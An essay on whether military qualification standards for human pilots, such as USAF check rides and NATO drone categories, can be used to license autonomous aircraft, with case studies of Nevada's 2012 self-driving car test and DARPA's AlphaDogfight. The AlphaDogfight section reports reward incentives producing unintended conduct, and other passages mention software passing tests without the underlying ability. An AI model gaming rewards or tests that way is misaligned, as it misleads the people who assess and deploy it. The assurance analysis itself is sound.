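# Can the Standards That Qualify Human Operators Qualify Military Autonomous Systems?

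## How armed forces qualify human operators

A military qualification is an authority's formal finding, after a standard evaluation, that a person may perform stated tasks. Pilots, gunners, drivers and drone crews all work under such qualifications, and commanders rely on them when sending people on missions. Armed forces are also acquiring machines that do some of the same work without a person directing each action, and someone has to decide whether those machines are fit for a mission. Can the scheme that qualifies people be used to make that decision?

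An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without further direction from a person. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system more narrowly, as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator is the person who flies, drives, fires or supervises a system. A drone that finds its own way home is an autonomous system, but it is an autonomous weapon system only if it can also select and attack a target without further intervention by an operator.

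Suppose an air force buys an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft that carries cameras and radar but no weapons. Staff officers give it a list of places to photograph, a deadline and a map of the airspace it must avoid. Nobody steers the aircraft. It plans its own route, and plans another if weather, fuel or an unexpected air-defence radar makes the first unworkable. It is an autonomous system but not an autonomous weapon system, and it does work that a qualified pilot would otherwise do.

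### From selection to the check ride

An air force screens applicants well before they fly, using medical examinations, aptitude tests, interviews and security checks, and it rejects some at every step. Those who pass train in stages. The U.S. Air Force's *RC-26B Aircrew Training* (2012), which covers a small crewed surveillance aircraft, divides this training in the usual way. Qualification training prepares crew members for basic, non-tactical duties. Mission qualification training prepares them to carry out their unit's mission in a particular aircraft. Continuation training then maintains and builds on those skills. The U.S. Air Force (2026) also provides for simulator, flying and continuation training in its newest training manual for crews of the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft and the real aircraft most similar to the invented one.

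The training a drone crew needs depends on what it will fly and where. The United States used to have one minimum standard for all its services. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Unmanned Aircraft Systems Minimum Training Standards* (2011) identified the least that a drone crew member had to know to support a joint commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cancellation of CJCS Instruction 3255.01* (2025) withdrew that standard on 28 August 2025, stating that it had served its purpose, and named no replacement.

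The NATO allies still share one. A standards catalogue lists NATO's *Minimum Training Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operators and Pilots* (2019) as the current edition, and a revision has been in preparation for some time. Haider (2024), in *Introducing NATO’s New UAS Training Methodology*, described the draft, which sorts operations by risk into three categories:

- Open covers small drones that stay within the operator's sight, typically below 400 feet and away from crowded airspace. The training is basic.
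- Specific covers flights beyond visual range or in controlled airspace. A drone that can release a weapon heavier than one kilogram belongs here at the least.
- Certified covers large, long-range aircraft, and its training is comparable to that of pilots who sit in the aircraft they fly.

Planners find the category by scoring the aircraft's weight, its armament, any passengers, the class of airspace and whether the drone leaves the operator's sight. The total score determines how much training the crew must have, though some answers set a minimum category. NATO reserves the word "pilot" for someone trained to the standard of crewed aviation, and calls anyone else at the controls an "operator". NATO's *Guidance for the Training of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operators* (2016) had already noted that a standard set of requirements is not easy to prescribe because drones differ so much in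 design and mission.

The hypothetical aircraft would very likely be classed as Certified. Its weight and airspace pose the same risk whether a person or a machine plans the route, so the half of the NATO scheme based on them applies without difficulty, but the other half is a syllabus for human operators.

To qualify in the US Air Force, a crew member must not only train but also pass an evaluation under the U.S. Air Force's *Aircrew Standardization and Evaluation Program* (2021), which governs examinations across the service's flying units. The 2021 edition is still in use; Air Combat Command's supplement to it, *Aircrew Standardization and Evaluation Program* (2022), was due for review, and the command certified it as current in July 2025. The manual separates four qualifications, each with its own evaluation. A basic qualification lets a crew member perform the ordinary duties of a position,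 and an instrument qualification lets a pilot fly under instrument rules. A mission qualification lets a crew member use the aircraft for the unit's operational task, and an instructor qualification lets a crew member teach and supervise others in the air.

The evaluation includes written examinations. For the basic qualification, candidates take one open-book and one closed-book examination, and pilots take another for the instrument qualification. The pass mark is 85 per cent. If the aircraft has "boldface" procedures, the emergency actions that crews must know by heart, candidates take a separate examination on them. The pass mark for this one is 100 per cent, so candidates must give every action in the right order, though not necessarily word for word. U.S. Air Force units that hold prepared examinations must change at least half the questions every calendar year, and crews never see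 the question bank for the open-book examination. Candidates who fail an examination other than the boldface one take a different version next time and fly only under supervision until they pass.

Candidates must also show what they would do when things go wrong. Under the U.S. Air Force's *RQ-4—Aircrew Evaluation Criteria* (2024), the companion volume for Global Hawk crews, examiners test this in a simulator, or with oral questions if no suitable trainer is available. For the basic qualification, pilots must handle at least one abnormal or emergency procedure in each phase of flight: before takeoff, during takeoff, in the cruise and on landing. They fail the whole test if they get the procedure wrong for stopping a taxiing aircraft or aborting a takeoff.

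The crew member then takes a check ride, a graded flight in which an examiner judges whether he or she meets the standard. Global Hawk pilots take theirs in a ground station. Commanders choose examiners from their most experienced instructors, and examiners may normally grade only the kinds of mission they are qualified in. Some check rides come without notice, so the crew learns of the examination only once normal preparation for the mission has begun, and the commander gets a sample of how people perform on an ordinary day.

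### The signature, the expiry date and the ways to lose a qualification

The examiner records the result on a certificate and signs it. A reviewing officer signs next, then a final approving officer, and finally the examinee, to acknowledge the debriefing and any action that follows. Nobody may sign twice. An officer who disagrees can mark "Do Not Concur" and give reasons but cannot change the examiner's grade. For some roles, such as aircraft commander or instructor, a squadron commander must also separately review and certify the person before he or she may serve.

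A periodic evaluation expires on the last day of the seventeenth month after the month of the check ride, so a pilot who passed on 9 October 2014 stayed qualified until 31 March 2016. Crew members retake the examination in the last six months of that period. A squadron commander can extend the date by up to three months for listed reasons, such as a conflicting deployment. Under a separate requirement called currency, a pilot must have performed a task recently for a qualification to stay valid. A pilot whose currency lapses may have to fly another evaluation that covers at least the lapsed items.

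When someone fails the examination, the squadron commander takes them off mission-ready status the same day. They then fly the affected tasks under supervision until they pass a re-examination, which they must do by the end of the third month after the failure. A different examiner should give the re-examination. The candidate has to bring every failed area up to standard, and a good overall impression does not make up for an area that is still below it.

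A commander can also remove a qualification without an examination, usually for a breach of flying discipline or safety. The U.S. Air Force extends this power to conduct unrelated to flying, but only if the conduct directly affects the commander's confidence in the person's ability to operate the aircraft safely. The manual's example is a lapse of judgement "significant enough to cast doubt on the crewmember’s decision-making abilities".

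### What the examiner grades

The examiner gives each area of the check ride one of three grades. Q means the candidate performed within the tolerances and showed satisfactory knowledge. Q- means "limited knowledge and/or marginal performance", with no danger to the flight and no breach of discipline. U means unqualified. From these grades and the paper results, the examiner sets an overall level of Q1 (fully satisfactory), Q2 (safe, but usually with more training required) or Q3 (failed). In the few areas classed as critical, the examiner can give only Q or U, and a single U makes the overall result Q3.

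The Global Hawk criteria cover 39 areas for pilots and sensor operators together. A few of the criteria are numerical. For example, a pilot who computes takeoff and landing distances to within 500 feet, and speeds to within 5 knots, earns a Q for that area, while errors of up to 800 feet and 8 knots earn a Q-. Most of the criteria are verbal, including nearly all of those that apply to the invented aircraft. The table gives five of these, with the U.S. Air Force's words in quotation marks.

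| Area | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| In-flight checks and planning | "Effectively adapted to dynamic mission plan changes" | "Unable to re-plan in-flight or adapt to changing mission requirements" |
| Contingency management | Understood every contingency mode and decided in good time whether to use one | Made no decision, broke a clearance or the rules of engagement, or used unsafe logic |
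| Mission execution | "Applied tactics consistent with the threat, current directives, and good judgment" | Could not accomplish the mission because of major errors |
| Airmanship and situational awareness (critical) | "Made appropriate decisions based on available information" | Showed poor judgement to a degree that could have compromised flight safety |
| Flight and crew discipline (critical) | "Correctly adapted to meet new situational demands" | "Violated or ignored rules or instructions" |

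Nobody could apply these criteria mechanically. "Appropriate", "effectively" and "good judgment" mean very little to anyone who hasn't flown the mission. The Air Force warns examiners that the criteria "cannot cover every situation", and it makes their judgement "the determining factor" in the overall level. The published criteria are therefore only part of the standard a candidate faces, and the rest depends on the examiner's judgement.

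### What nobody grades

None of the 39 areas covers temperament or loyalty. Examiners grade judgement under airmanship and mission execution, but they can grade only as much of it as a single flight requires, which is little when the flight is quiet and the weather is good.

Armed forces do assess these qualities, but elsewhere and with much less documentation. Selection boards and security investigators form a first view of a person's reliability before training starts. Instructors add to it over months of watching how the student takes criticism or behaves when tired. The squadron commander has the final say, both when certifying someone to command an aircraft and afterwards, when the commander sees them daily in the unit and hears about them from others. A commander who has doubts can keep someone off particular duties without changing their formal qualification.

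Some training standards do name qualities of this sort. *Uncrewed aircraft systems* (2026), a civil standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), lists attitude alongside knowledge and skill among the criteria for remote pilots. Air Force examiners do not assess whether a pilot is loyal to his own side. The closest area they grade is discipline, which amounts to following the rules on a flight while an examiner is watching.

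It is hard to tell how much of the system's reliability comes from this informal layer, since hardly any of it is graded. The commander's power to downgrade an operator is probably the best sign that it matters. The Air Force allows a lapse on the ground to end a qualification to fly, which treats conduct in one part of life as evidence about conduct in another. This inference is fallible but reasonable for people, because the same person who drives home drunk off duty also plans the route at work.

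### People pass evaluations, equipment passes tests

Armed forces approve equipment through a different process, called test and evaluation, which is the collection and judgement of evidence about how equipment performs before and after it enters service. A test team measures prototypes or early production models against written requirements. For a reconnaissance aircraft, these might cover endurance, image sharpness and the rate of engine failures. If the results are good enough, an authority accepts the design, and the acceptance covers every aircraft the factory then builds to it, whereas a pilot's certificate covers only that pilot.

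Equipment testing and operator qualification complement each other, and there has always been a qualified person to deal with whatever the equipment tests missed. The Global Hawk, for example, is already heavily automated. It flies a mission plan under software control and has programmed reactions to events such as a lost communications link. Engineers and testers establish that those reactions work as designed, while the pilot has to know what they are and decide whether to let them run. The check ride examines this knowledge and judgment. Under the U.S. Air Force's criteria, a pilot earns a U who "failed to anticipate air vehicle actions dictated by the software and mission plan" while handing the aircraft from one ground station to another. When the system changes, the operations group commander decides whether the change is minor or major. A minor change requires the crew to have some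 training and a squadron commander's certification, and a major one requires a new evaluation.

Now take that person out and put the invented aircraft through each route in turn.

On the qualification route, some parts of the examination become too easy to be informative. A tolerance of 500 feet allows for errors in human arithmetic, and a computer will meet it every time. Other criteria can be met without the quality they are meant to test. A pilot earns a Q for mission preparation partly by asking the rest of the crew for feedback and looking for weak spots in the plan, which are signs of care in a person. An engineer could make the aircraft request comments before every flight, which would satisfy the wording without adding any of the care the examiner is looking for.

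The remedies for mistakes don't transfer well either. When a human candidate makes a small mistake, the examiner explains it in the debriefing and checks that the candidate has understood. When an autonomous aircraft makes one, someone rewrites or retrains the software. The new version may behave differently in situations unrelated to the mistake, so it is arguably a new candidate.

Air Force examiners are qualified in the missions they grade, but nobody has ever been qualified in flying this mission the way the invented aircraft flies it. The Air Force faces a version of this problem whenever it introduces a new aircraft and has no examiners for it. It appoints an "initial cadre" and chooses the first instructors from people who are already current and qualified as instructors in another aircraft. This works because a person's record in one aircraft is good evidence of how they will do in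 the next, but the invented aircraft has no earlier record.

The first difficulty with the equipment route is writing the requirement. A test team can measure endurance because someone has specified how many hours the aircraft must stay up. To test the choice of flight route, someone has to specify what makes a route good, including in conditions that nobody thought to list. The Air Force has never had to write that down for its pilots. It required "good judgment" and relied on examiners to recognise it during the check ride and on pilots to exercise it on every flight afterwards.

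Test and evaluation has coped for decades with machines that take over operators' work, such as autopilots and cruise missiles. In those cases a person has chosen the course, and the tests only have to establish that the machine keeps to it. With the invented aircraft, the tests have to assess the machine's choice of course. The distinction isn't sharp. A Global Hawk's reaction to a lost link is already a small choice that somebody made in advance, and ordinary testing could probably handle an aircraft that picked among three approved routes without much difficulty. Testing becomes harder as the machine faces more situations in which it has to decide something its designers did not decide for it.

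A sensible reply is to test the airframe and sensors as equipment and examine the route-planning as one would examine a pilot. Schemes for licensing machines partly do this. The split works for fuel, navigation and much of contingency management, where an examiner can say fairly exactly what the correct action would have been. It works least well for airmanship, safety and discipline, the three critical areas of the Global Hawk check ride. A single U in any of them fails the candidate, and an examiner recognises a pass largely by knowing what a competent and conscientious pilot would have done.

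## What a human examination takes for granted about the candidate

On a check ride, the examiner watches a small part of what the pilot will have to do over the next 18 months and draws a conclusion about the rest. Examination designers use the term "validity" for how well a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. The same result can support one conclusion and not another. Passing an eye test shows that a pilot can read small letters at a distance, but not that he or she can land an aircraft.

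Military examiners rely heavily on inference. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-2MQ-9V2* (2023), the crew standard for the armed MQ-9 Reaper drone, gives an example of how to record target acquisition on a check ride. The crew in the example makes two attempts, a planned one that succeeds and an improvised one that fails. Two attempts provide almost no statistical evidence, but an examiner can still draw some conclusions from them. The examiner reasons that a crew who found this vehicle did so by interpreting the image and matching it to a description, and that people who can do that can find other vehicles in other places. The flight is evidence only that the crew found this vehicle, so the examiner relies on a lifetime's experience of people for the rest of the inference.

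Now suppose a machine finds the same vehicle. Its developers trained it on pictures in which vehicles nearly always stood on roads, so it learned to detect warm rectangles on roads. It earns the same mark as the crew but will miss a truck parked in an orchard. Although the examiner saw the same performance from both, only the crew's was good evidence of an ability to find vehicles.

### Deriving a machine's requirements from a human licence

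In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) proposed that if a machine is to take over work for which people need a licence, its assessors should study the licence and ask what each part of it does. They expected this method to be widely usable because the fields that most need certified machines are likely to be those that already license people.

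The assessors start with what the licence tests. They can assess physical skills, such as the fine adjustments needed to land an aircraft, by using simulation and testing the component skills separately. Knowledge is harder to assess. A written exam works for people because their memory is limited, so they have to reason about the subject to answer the questions. Software could store the whole manual and answer every question without being able to apply any of it, even if the questions changed every year, as the Air Force's do. Fisher and colleagues therefore replace the written exam with scenarios in which the machine behaves correctly only if it applies the knowledge. The alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a stated property always holds in the software or in a model of it.

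Some licences also test whether a person understands which rules matter most. Suppose a drone is about to crash and can either cross a forbidden boundary and come down on empty land or stay inside it and come down on a town. A competent operator tells air traffic control and crosses the boundary. If engineers wrote a machine's priorities as explicit rules, assessors can check them directly. Otherwise, they have to stage such dilemmas and observe what the machine does.

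The licence also assumes some abilities without testing them, because nearly every adult has them. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, for example, and can recognise a bad noise without having heard it before. Fisher and colleagues also list self-preservation and an unwillingness to hurt others, though these are values rather than abilities. They would not check autonomous systems for some traits that concern examiners of people, such as aggression, impulsiveness and a big ego. That seems safe for software whose engineers wrote out its rules, but it is more doubtful for software trained by trial and error, which can acquire habits that an examiner would call aggressive in a pilot.

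The assessors then list the relevant laws and their justified exceptions, including laws that the human examination leaves out. They need to know which rules are absolute, which can be overridden, and how bad each possible outcome is. For example, a drone that must come down on either a heap of rubbish or the parked car beside it should choose the rubbish, and somebody has to write that preference into the requirements.

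Finally, they examine the interface, the cockpit or ground station through which a person does the job. Its designers assumed a user with hands, a minimum reaction time and a need for a moment to get oriented before taking over. They also relied on the user's common sense. For example, no instrument indicates that a wing has come off, because any pilot would notice. If software takes the pilot's place, engineers can keep the interface, add to it or replace it, and in each case they have to find out what the person was contributing.

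The method also removes requirements. An autopilot used only at cruising altitude doesn't have to show that it can land, although every human pilot does. But assessors can't use the method to tell when their list of assumed abilities is complete. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to list what a system must never do, because people seldom write down what every operator already knows.

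### Four abilities that examiners don't test

The Global Hawk criteria have separate areas for briefings, fuel and radio procedure, but none for the following abilities, which all three depend on.

**Seeing and recognising objects.** A doctor tests a pilot's eyesight, but nobody tests whether the pilot can tell a lorry from a barn. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) explained in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that people simply see what is in a scene, whereas a machine has to determine whether a sensor signal indicates an object at all, what kind of object it is and how many there are. Its designers have to provide for each of these steps. A machine can pass a test without a general ability to recognise objects if the test scenes look like those in its training data. It can also pass and still be easy to deceive. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) noted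 in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three workshops, that attackers can design images to fool the software that classifies objects. An enemy in war has every reason to look for this weakness, and examiners have never had to check pilots for it.

**Common sense.** In one accident Fisher and colleagues mention, an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. The U.S. Air Force criteria for the Global Hawk list more than 40 emergencies and system faults under separate headings, including tyre failure, engine fire, icing and loss of electrical power. If the examiner set these one at a time, a machine with a correct procedure for each would do very well, even if it could not work out that a dozen alerts have one cause.

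**Carrying a skill to a new setting.** Air Force examiners can take a simulator test as evidence of how a pilot will fly the aircraft, because someone who has learned a procedure in one setting can usually perform it in another that looks and feels slightly different. Software may pass the same test by relying on a feature of the simulator that the real world lacks. Topcu and colleagues concluded that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in the context it was made for. They added that the surroundings of autonomous systems can change abruptly and may include adversaries.

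**Noticing one's own confusion.** A pilot who loses track of the aircraft's position usually notices and slows down, asks someone or turns back. Examiners rely on this, yet they tend to mark pilots down for showing signs of it. A Global Hawk pilot who is "hesitant in application of procedures" on takeoff gets a Q-, as does one who is slow to analyse a malfunction. That is reasonable for people, whose hesitation usually means they haven't practised enough. But a machine with no measure of its own uncertainty never hesitates, so on these items it would outscore a machine that stops to check.

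Some machines may well have all four abilities to a useful degree, but passing the human examination is poor evidence that they do. Sparrow and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, wrote for the Pentagon's office for developmental testing that armed forces have traditionally relied on human training and common sense to avoid some kinds of failure. When a machine takes over the task, they wrote, testers have to rule out those failures explicitly and may need new methods and resources to do it.

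This consequence applies to machines that combine many inputs into a picture of their surroundings and use it to work out possible actions, as the hypothetical reconnaissance aircraft must. Sparrow and colleagues exempted systems such as anti-lock brakes, which compare a few sensor readings with fixed thresholds and which ordinary tests cover well.

### One graded item, written out for a machine

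Area 6 of the Global Hawk check ride covers in-flight checks and planning. To earn a Q, a pilot must show the ability to "adjust mission profile to comply with time and fuel limitations", and with the weather and the mission's aims.

Suppose that halfway through a flight a controller reports a new air-defence radar beside the third site on the list, while storms build over the fourth. The pilot drops the third site, goes round the storms, photographs everything else before the deadline and lands with the required fuel. The examiner writes Q. The invented aircraft then flies the same mission and makes the same choices. To draw the same conclusion about the aircraft as the examiner drew about the pilot, its testers would need at least the following additional tests.

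| What the examiner assumes about a pilot | Additional test for the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Recognises a threat however the news arrives | Report the same radar through the aircraft's own sensors, then by data message, then in two messages that disagree about its position. Include a harmless weather radar that the aircraft should ignore. |
| Understands a controller on the radio | Give the change by voice over a poor connection. If the aircraft takes only data messages, test what it does when a controller has no means of sending one. |
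| Knows that fuel doesn't increase in flight | Freeze the fuel reading, then make it rise. The aircraft should treat the gauge as faulty. |
| Queries an order that makes no sense | Swap two digits so that a bridge on the list lies in the open sea, or set a deadline that has already passed. |
| Doesn't go home at the first difficulty | Set a minimum number of sites for each degree of disruption, and fail the aircraft if it photographs fewer. |
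| Knows which rules give way in an emergency | Fail the engine where the aircraft can reach only a town or an empty piece of forbidden airspace. |
| Replans as well in strange country as at home | Repeat the mission over terrain, weather and radar types that the developers never had. |
| Knows when there is no good plan | Withdraw information step by step. The aircraft should report the problem in time and follow its fallback, but not while it still has enough information to continue. |
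| Would never do anything plainly absurd | Feed in changing reports for hours and look for behaviour such as switching between two routes until the fuel runs low. |

The row on going home adapts an example from Fisher and colleagues. An automated air traffic control system could guarantee that no two aircraft ever collide by keeping them all on the ground, so its requirements must include a minimum amount of traffic to handle. Similarly, an aircraft that turned back whenever anything changed would never break an airspace rule or run out of fuel. The Air Force needs no such minimum for its pilots because an examiner would quickly notice one who kept turning back.

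One sentence of the human standard has become nine tests, each with many variants, and another tester would have written a different nine. To write each row, a tester imagines a competent pilot and asks what that pilot would do without being told. Testers can get better at this with practice and by studying accident reports, but they will still miss things, and they are most likely to miss whatever seems too obvious to mention.

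Other items would need far less. For general aircraft control, Reaper pilots earn a Q if they hold altitude to within 150 feet and fly no more than 10 knots too fast or 5 knots too slow. This item measures the required performance directly, and testers would mainly have to repeat it in different conditions. Even when a Reaper lands itself, the examiner grades the crew on how they monitor the landing and whether they intervene correctly and in time.

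### Google's car in Las Vegas, May 2012

On 1 May 2012, Nevada officials gave a self-driving Toyota Prius a test very close to a human driving test. Two examiners from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles sat in the back while the car drove 22 kilometres around Las Vegas, and Chris Urmson, a Google engineer, sat in the driver's seat in case anything went wrong. For each traffic situation, the examiners recorded whether the car managed alone, needed some help or handed over control completely. The car passed. Popular Science's *Nevada Issues a Driver’s License to Google’s Self-Driving Car* (2012) reported that it had to drive "flawlessly" to do so.

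The test looks different in the examiners' log, which Harris obtained with related emails under freedom of information law for *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*. Google had mapped the area beforehand, proposed the route and set limits on the road and weather conditions. The car did very well in ordinary traffic. It stopped for pedestrians, joined a freeway smoothly and dealt safely with a cyclist who wove in front of it. One examiner thought it might be too cautious near some traffic lights. At a road partly closed for construction, it switched back and forth between automatic and manual modes and then braked to a halt, and Urmson had to take over. It also needed help with some turns, but the examiner didn't note the circumstances. Google's engineers took control twice in all, and a learner whose instructor had to do that would normally fail.

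The route included no roundabouts, railway crossings, unpaved roads or school zones. Google had told the department before the test that roundabouts were particularly difficult. Bruce Breslow, who ran the department and was one of the examiners, wrote to colleagues that they couldn't fail an applicant for not managing a traffic circle if the applicant said the vehicle couldn't yet handle one.

Breslow's reasoning is sound if the licence then keeps the car away from roundabouts, but not if anyone treats the pass as a general one. Many people pass their driving test without meeting a roundabout, and the examiner can assume that someone who copes with a four-way stop will work out how to use one. The department could not assume this of the Prius and had only Google's written assurances that its cars could operate safely at roundabouts and had coped well with rain in California. After a further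 test in Carson City, the state issued a testing licence, and the car had its special number plates by 4 May.

The stop at the construction site is the most informative event in the log. The car did not drive into the works, so in a sense it responded safely to a situation it could not handle. But it stopped in the road and left Urmson to solve the problem, and a car with nobody in the driver's seat would have needed another solution. An examiner using a form designed for ordinary traffic might easily record the stop as a minor flaw.

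### AlphaDogfight, August 2020

The AlphaDogfight Trials tested whether software could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range, a skill that fighter pilots train for years to acquire. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the contest for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) described the format in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Eight teams took part, from small companies to a large defence contractor. In the finals, from 18 to 20 August 2020, their programs fought APL's own programs on the first day and one another on the second. On the third day the best four met in a knockout, and the winner fought an F-16 pilot. APL announced that the program from Heron Systems, a Maryland company, beat the pilot by five fights to none.

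DeMay and colleagues concluded that such programs could surpass human experts. The score supports this conclusion for manoeuvring in this simulator, although five fights against one man is a small sample and fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality. The score is much weaker evidence about air combat because of what the organisers had taken out of the task.

The simulator computed the state of each aircraft, so no program had to find its opponent with a camera or radar. The pilot's headset displayed figures for distance, altitude and closing speed that the organisers intended to match what the program received. This made the contest fairer, but it also meant that the contest did not test perception. Each fight involved one opponent, always an enemy, so neither side had to identify anyone. The rules never changed, which DeMay and colleagues gave as one reason the task suited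 reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. Another was that the simulator ran much faster than real time, which allowed a huge amount of practice.

The laboratory also gave the teams its own programs in advance to train against. In a human examination, this would be like giving candidates the questions beforehand, though it was sensible in a contest meant to speed up research. The fights with the pilot are better evidence of how Heron's program performed against an unfamiliar opponent, since it had presumably never faced him before.

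Heron's program won by flying straight at its opponents and firing as they closed, a difficult shot that fighter pilots seldom take. In a simulator, a collision means losing one round. DeMay and colleagues warned in their account of training that extra rewards for "good" behaviour can encourage conduct that nobody intended or that is "not in the spirit of the game". Whether the head-on attacks were a flaw or a discovery depends on how much weight the program would give to a real collision, which the contest could not show. Examiners rarely have to wonder how much a human pilot would care about colliding with another aircraft.

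DARPA (2020) did not treat the victory as a qualification, and announced that the wider programme would move on to testing the algorithms, and measuring pilots' trust in them, on real aircraft. On 2 May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force flew in an F-16 piloted by AI, after what Johns Hopkins APL called "a battery of tests" that had begun in April. Moscioni (2025), a former US Navy pilot, accepted in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* that the contest had shown AI to be viable in military aircraft. He still listed pilots' trust, errors and delays in the software, and ethics among the remaining limits. Under DARPA's plan, as he described it, a person may choose the strategy, the targets and the weapons while the machine handles the manoeuvring. Manoeuvring is roughly what the 2020 contest measured, so the contest is relevant evidence for the job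 this plan gives the machine.

### The human test as a minimum

The human examination could still serve as a minimum standard for machines, which would have to do what the Air Force demands of a newly qualified pilot. Similarly, Fisher and colleagues suggest that approval of an unmanned aircraft could begin with evidence that its software reaches the competence required of a human pilot. As an example, they cite work in which researchers formally verified a drone's decision-making software against some of the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules that pilots must know. They call this type of analysis "necessary, though not sufficient", because pilots also have airmanship and can cope with the unexpected. In 2020 they knew of no proposals for testing how a machine applies general principles in situations its rules don't cover.

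The reply is strongest when the machine fails. If an aircraft can't replan around a storm on a check ride, we can conclude that it can't be relied on to replan around storms, without a theory of its inner workings. We need assumptions about the candidate only to interpret a pass. The human test is therefore a good early filter, especially since it is cheap compared with the full set of trials and the examiners already know how to run it.

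A human examination needs editing before it is used on machines, or they will fail it for irrelevant reasons. A Global Hawk pilot can lose marks for a poorly organised briefing, but an aircraft should not lose marks because it gives no briefings. The editing has to be careful, because some of these items have a second purpose. The briefing also lets other people learn what the pilot intends and object to it, and they will need another way to do that when the planner is a machine.

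Topcu and colleagues were more sceptical. They concluded from their workshops that autonomous systems demand "a major re-think of assurance" rather than re-purposed existing practices, partly because it was unclear how anyone could write the specification that a system should meet. This is a good argument against using the human test as the whole assessment, but a weaker one against Fisher and colleagues, who use the human licence mainly as a source of questions and answer many of them by other means.

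The larger danger of a minimum standard is that people forget it is only a minimum. Nevada's officials knew what their test had left out and had a written record of it. But readers of Popular Science learned that a car had earned a driver's licence, and most would have assumed the licence meant the same thing as it does for a person.

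## Setting the missions, conditions and pass mark of a machine's licence

An authority can list the situations a licence covers, so that it permits only what the holder has shown in tests. An ordinary driving licence, for example, does not let its holder drive a bus or a motorcycle. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes that armed forces license machines in the same way. The authority would permit a system to carry out specified missions in specified conditions, with a specified degree of human direction or supervision. It would need enough assurance for that use, rather than proof beyond all doubt that the system is dependable.

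The proposal originated in the US defence research community. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) came from the testing group of the Autonomy Community of Interest, a network of defence researchers. Tate and colleagues took their list of four obstacles to testing from that group. An autonomous system can be in far too many states to test them all, its surroundings are unpredictable, its parts can interact to produce behaviour nobody designed, and people and machines communicate poorly. The same community advocated "pedigree-based training and licensure", where "pedigree" presumably means the record of how a system was built and how it has behaved since. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid the Institute for Defense Analyses to study the idea under that name.

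Tate and colleagues called their own version evidence-based licensure and borrowed much of it from software engineering. Engineers in aviation and medicine had found that checking how a team wrote its software was no longer enough to show that a complex product was safe, so they began to require evidence about the product as well. Autonomous systems require still more evidence, because each must also "dependably command itself".

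### A claim that someone can test

The scheme consists of dependability cases. Each contains an explicit claim about the system's behaviour, the evidence for it, and the argument that links the two. Broad claims rest on narrower ones. For example, the claim that an aircraft will not crash into obstacles rests partly on the claim that it can detect man-made structures in flight. A complete claim covers what must never happen and what must eventually happen.

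In a companion volume of technical appendices by Tate and colleagues, David Scheidt and Christine Piatko use a self-driving lorry to show how to attach measures to such claims. Some measures are pass-or-fail, such as whether the lorry stops within a set distance of a red light, and others are graded, such as how late it arrives. Scheidt and Piatko also list the conditions in which the lorry may drive at all, covering both the road and the lorry itself. For example, it must stay off rough ground, and its tyre pressures must each be between 50 and 60 pounds per square inch.

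For the invented reconnaissance aircraft, one claim might read as follows, with invented figures:

> On daylight photographic missions over flat ground, in wind of up to 15 knots and with nobody steering, when a controller reports a new closed area, the aircraft will send back a new plan within a minute, stay outside the area, photograph at least four-fifths of the sites still within reach, and land with fuel for another 45 minutes of flight.

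The opening words set the mission, the conditions and the way of operating, and the rest sets the behaviour. "Within reach" is the phrase most likely to cause arguments, because two experienced pilots could easily disagree about which sites the aircraft could have reached. The testers have to define it before the first flight.

### Light winds and flat ground first

Tate and colleagues illustrated the next step, setting the limits, with a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights and is almost identical to the invented one. In their example, high winds push the drone off its path and make its estimates of its own speed less accurate. This does little harm over open country but leads to collisions among trees, buildings and utility poles. Tate and colleagues therefore suggested a sequence of licences. The first covers light winds over flat terrain. The next two, which the drone can earn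 in either order, cover stronger winds over flat terrain and light winds among obstacles. The drone needs both to get a general licence, which allows it to fly among obstacles in stronger winds.

The general licence needs its own tests because an aircraft can handle two conditions separately and still fail when they occur together. Suppose the invented aircraft has to fly low, under cloud, at 50 metres per second, and its sensors detect a radio mast 1,500 metres ahead. In still air it has 30 seconds to avoid the mast. If it needs 25 seconds to recognise the mast, choose a new path and complete the turn, it passes every obstacle test in light winds. A tailwind of 20 metres per second raises its ground speed to 70 metres per second and leaves it about 21 seconds, so it hits the mast. Tests in strong winds over flat ground, and among masts on calm days, would not have revealed the problem.

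The licence can be divided further by the controller's role. A controller might approve every new route, be notified of each one with the power to object, or hear nothing until the aircraft lands. Two wind bands, two kinds of terrain and these three arrangements make 12 combinations, and the authority could license any of them separately. Tate and colleagues expected some arrangements to qualify well before others. In its summary of the approach, the Institute for Defense Analyses added that an authority might certify only the pairings of person and machine that work together dependably.

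An air force can start using the aircraft as soon as one of the narrow licences covers enough useful work. Tate and colleagues gave the example of a surveillance drone that its owners eventually want to fly by day and night in all weathers. It might enter service licensed to take pictures only in daylight, fair weather and low wind, and its flights would then supply evidence for a wider licence. This partly solves what Topcu and colleagues described as a chicken-or-egg dilemma, in which autonomous systems need proper assurance before they can be deployed at scale, but that assurance can't be completed until they are.

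The model for a machine's licence is the graduated licence for teenage drivers. In Maryland, as Scheidt and Piatko described the rules, new drivers without a qualified supervising driver may not carry passengers under 18, apart from close family, for the first 151 days. They may not drive alone between midnight and 5 a.m. except for listed reasons such as work or a school activity. An accident or a traffic offence restarts the 18-month provisional period.

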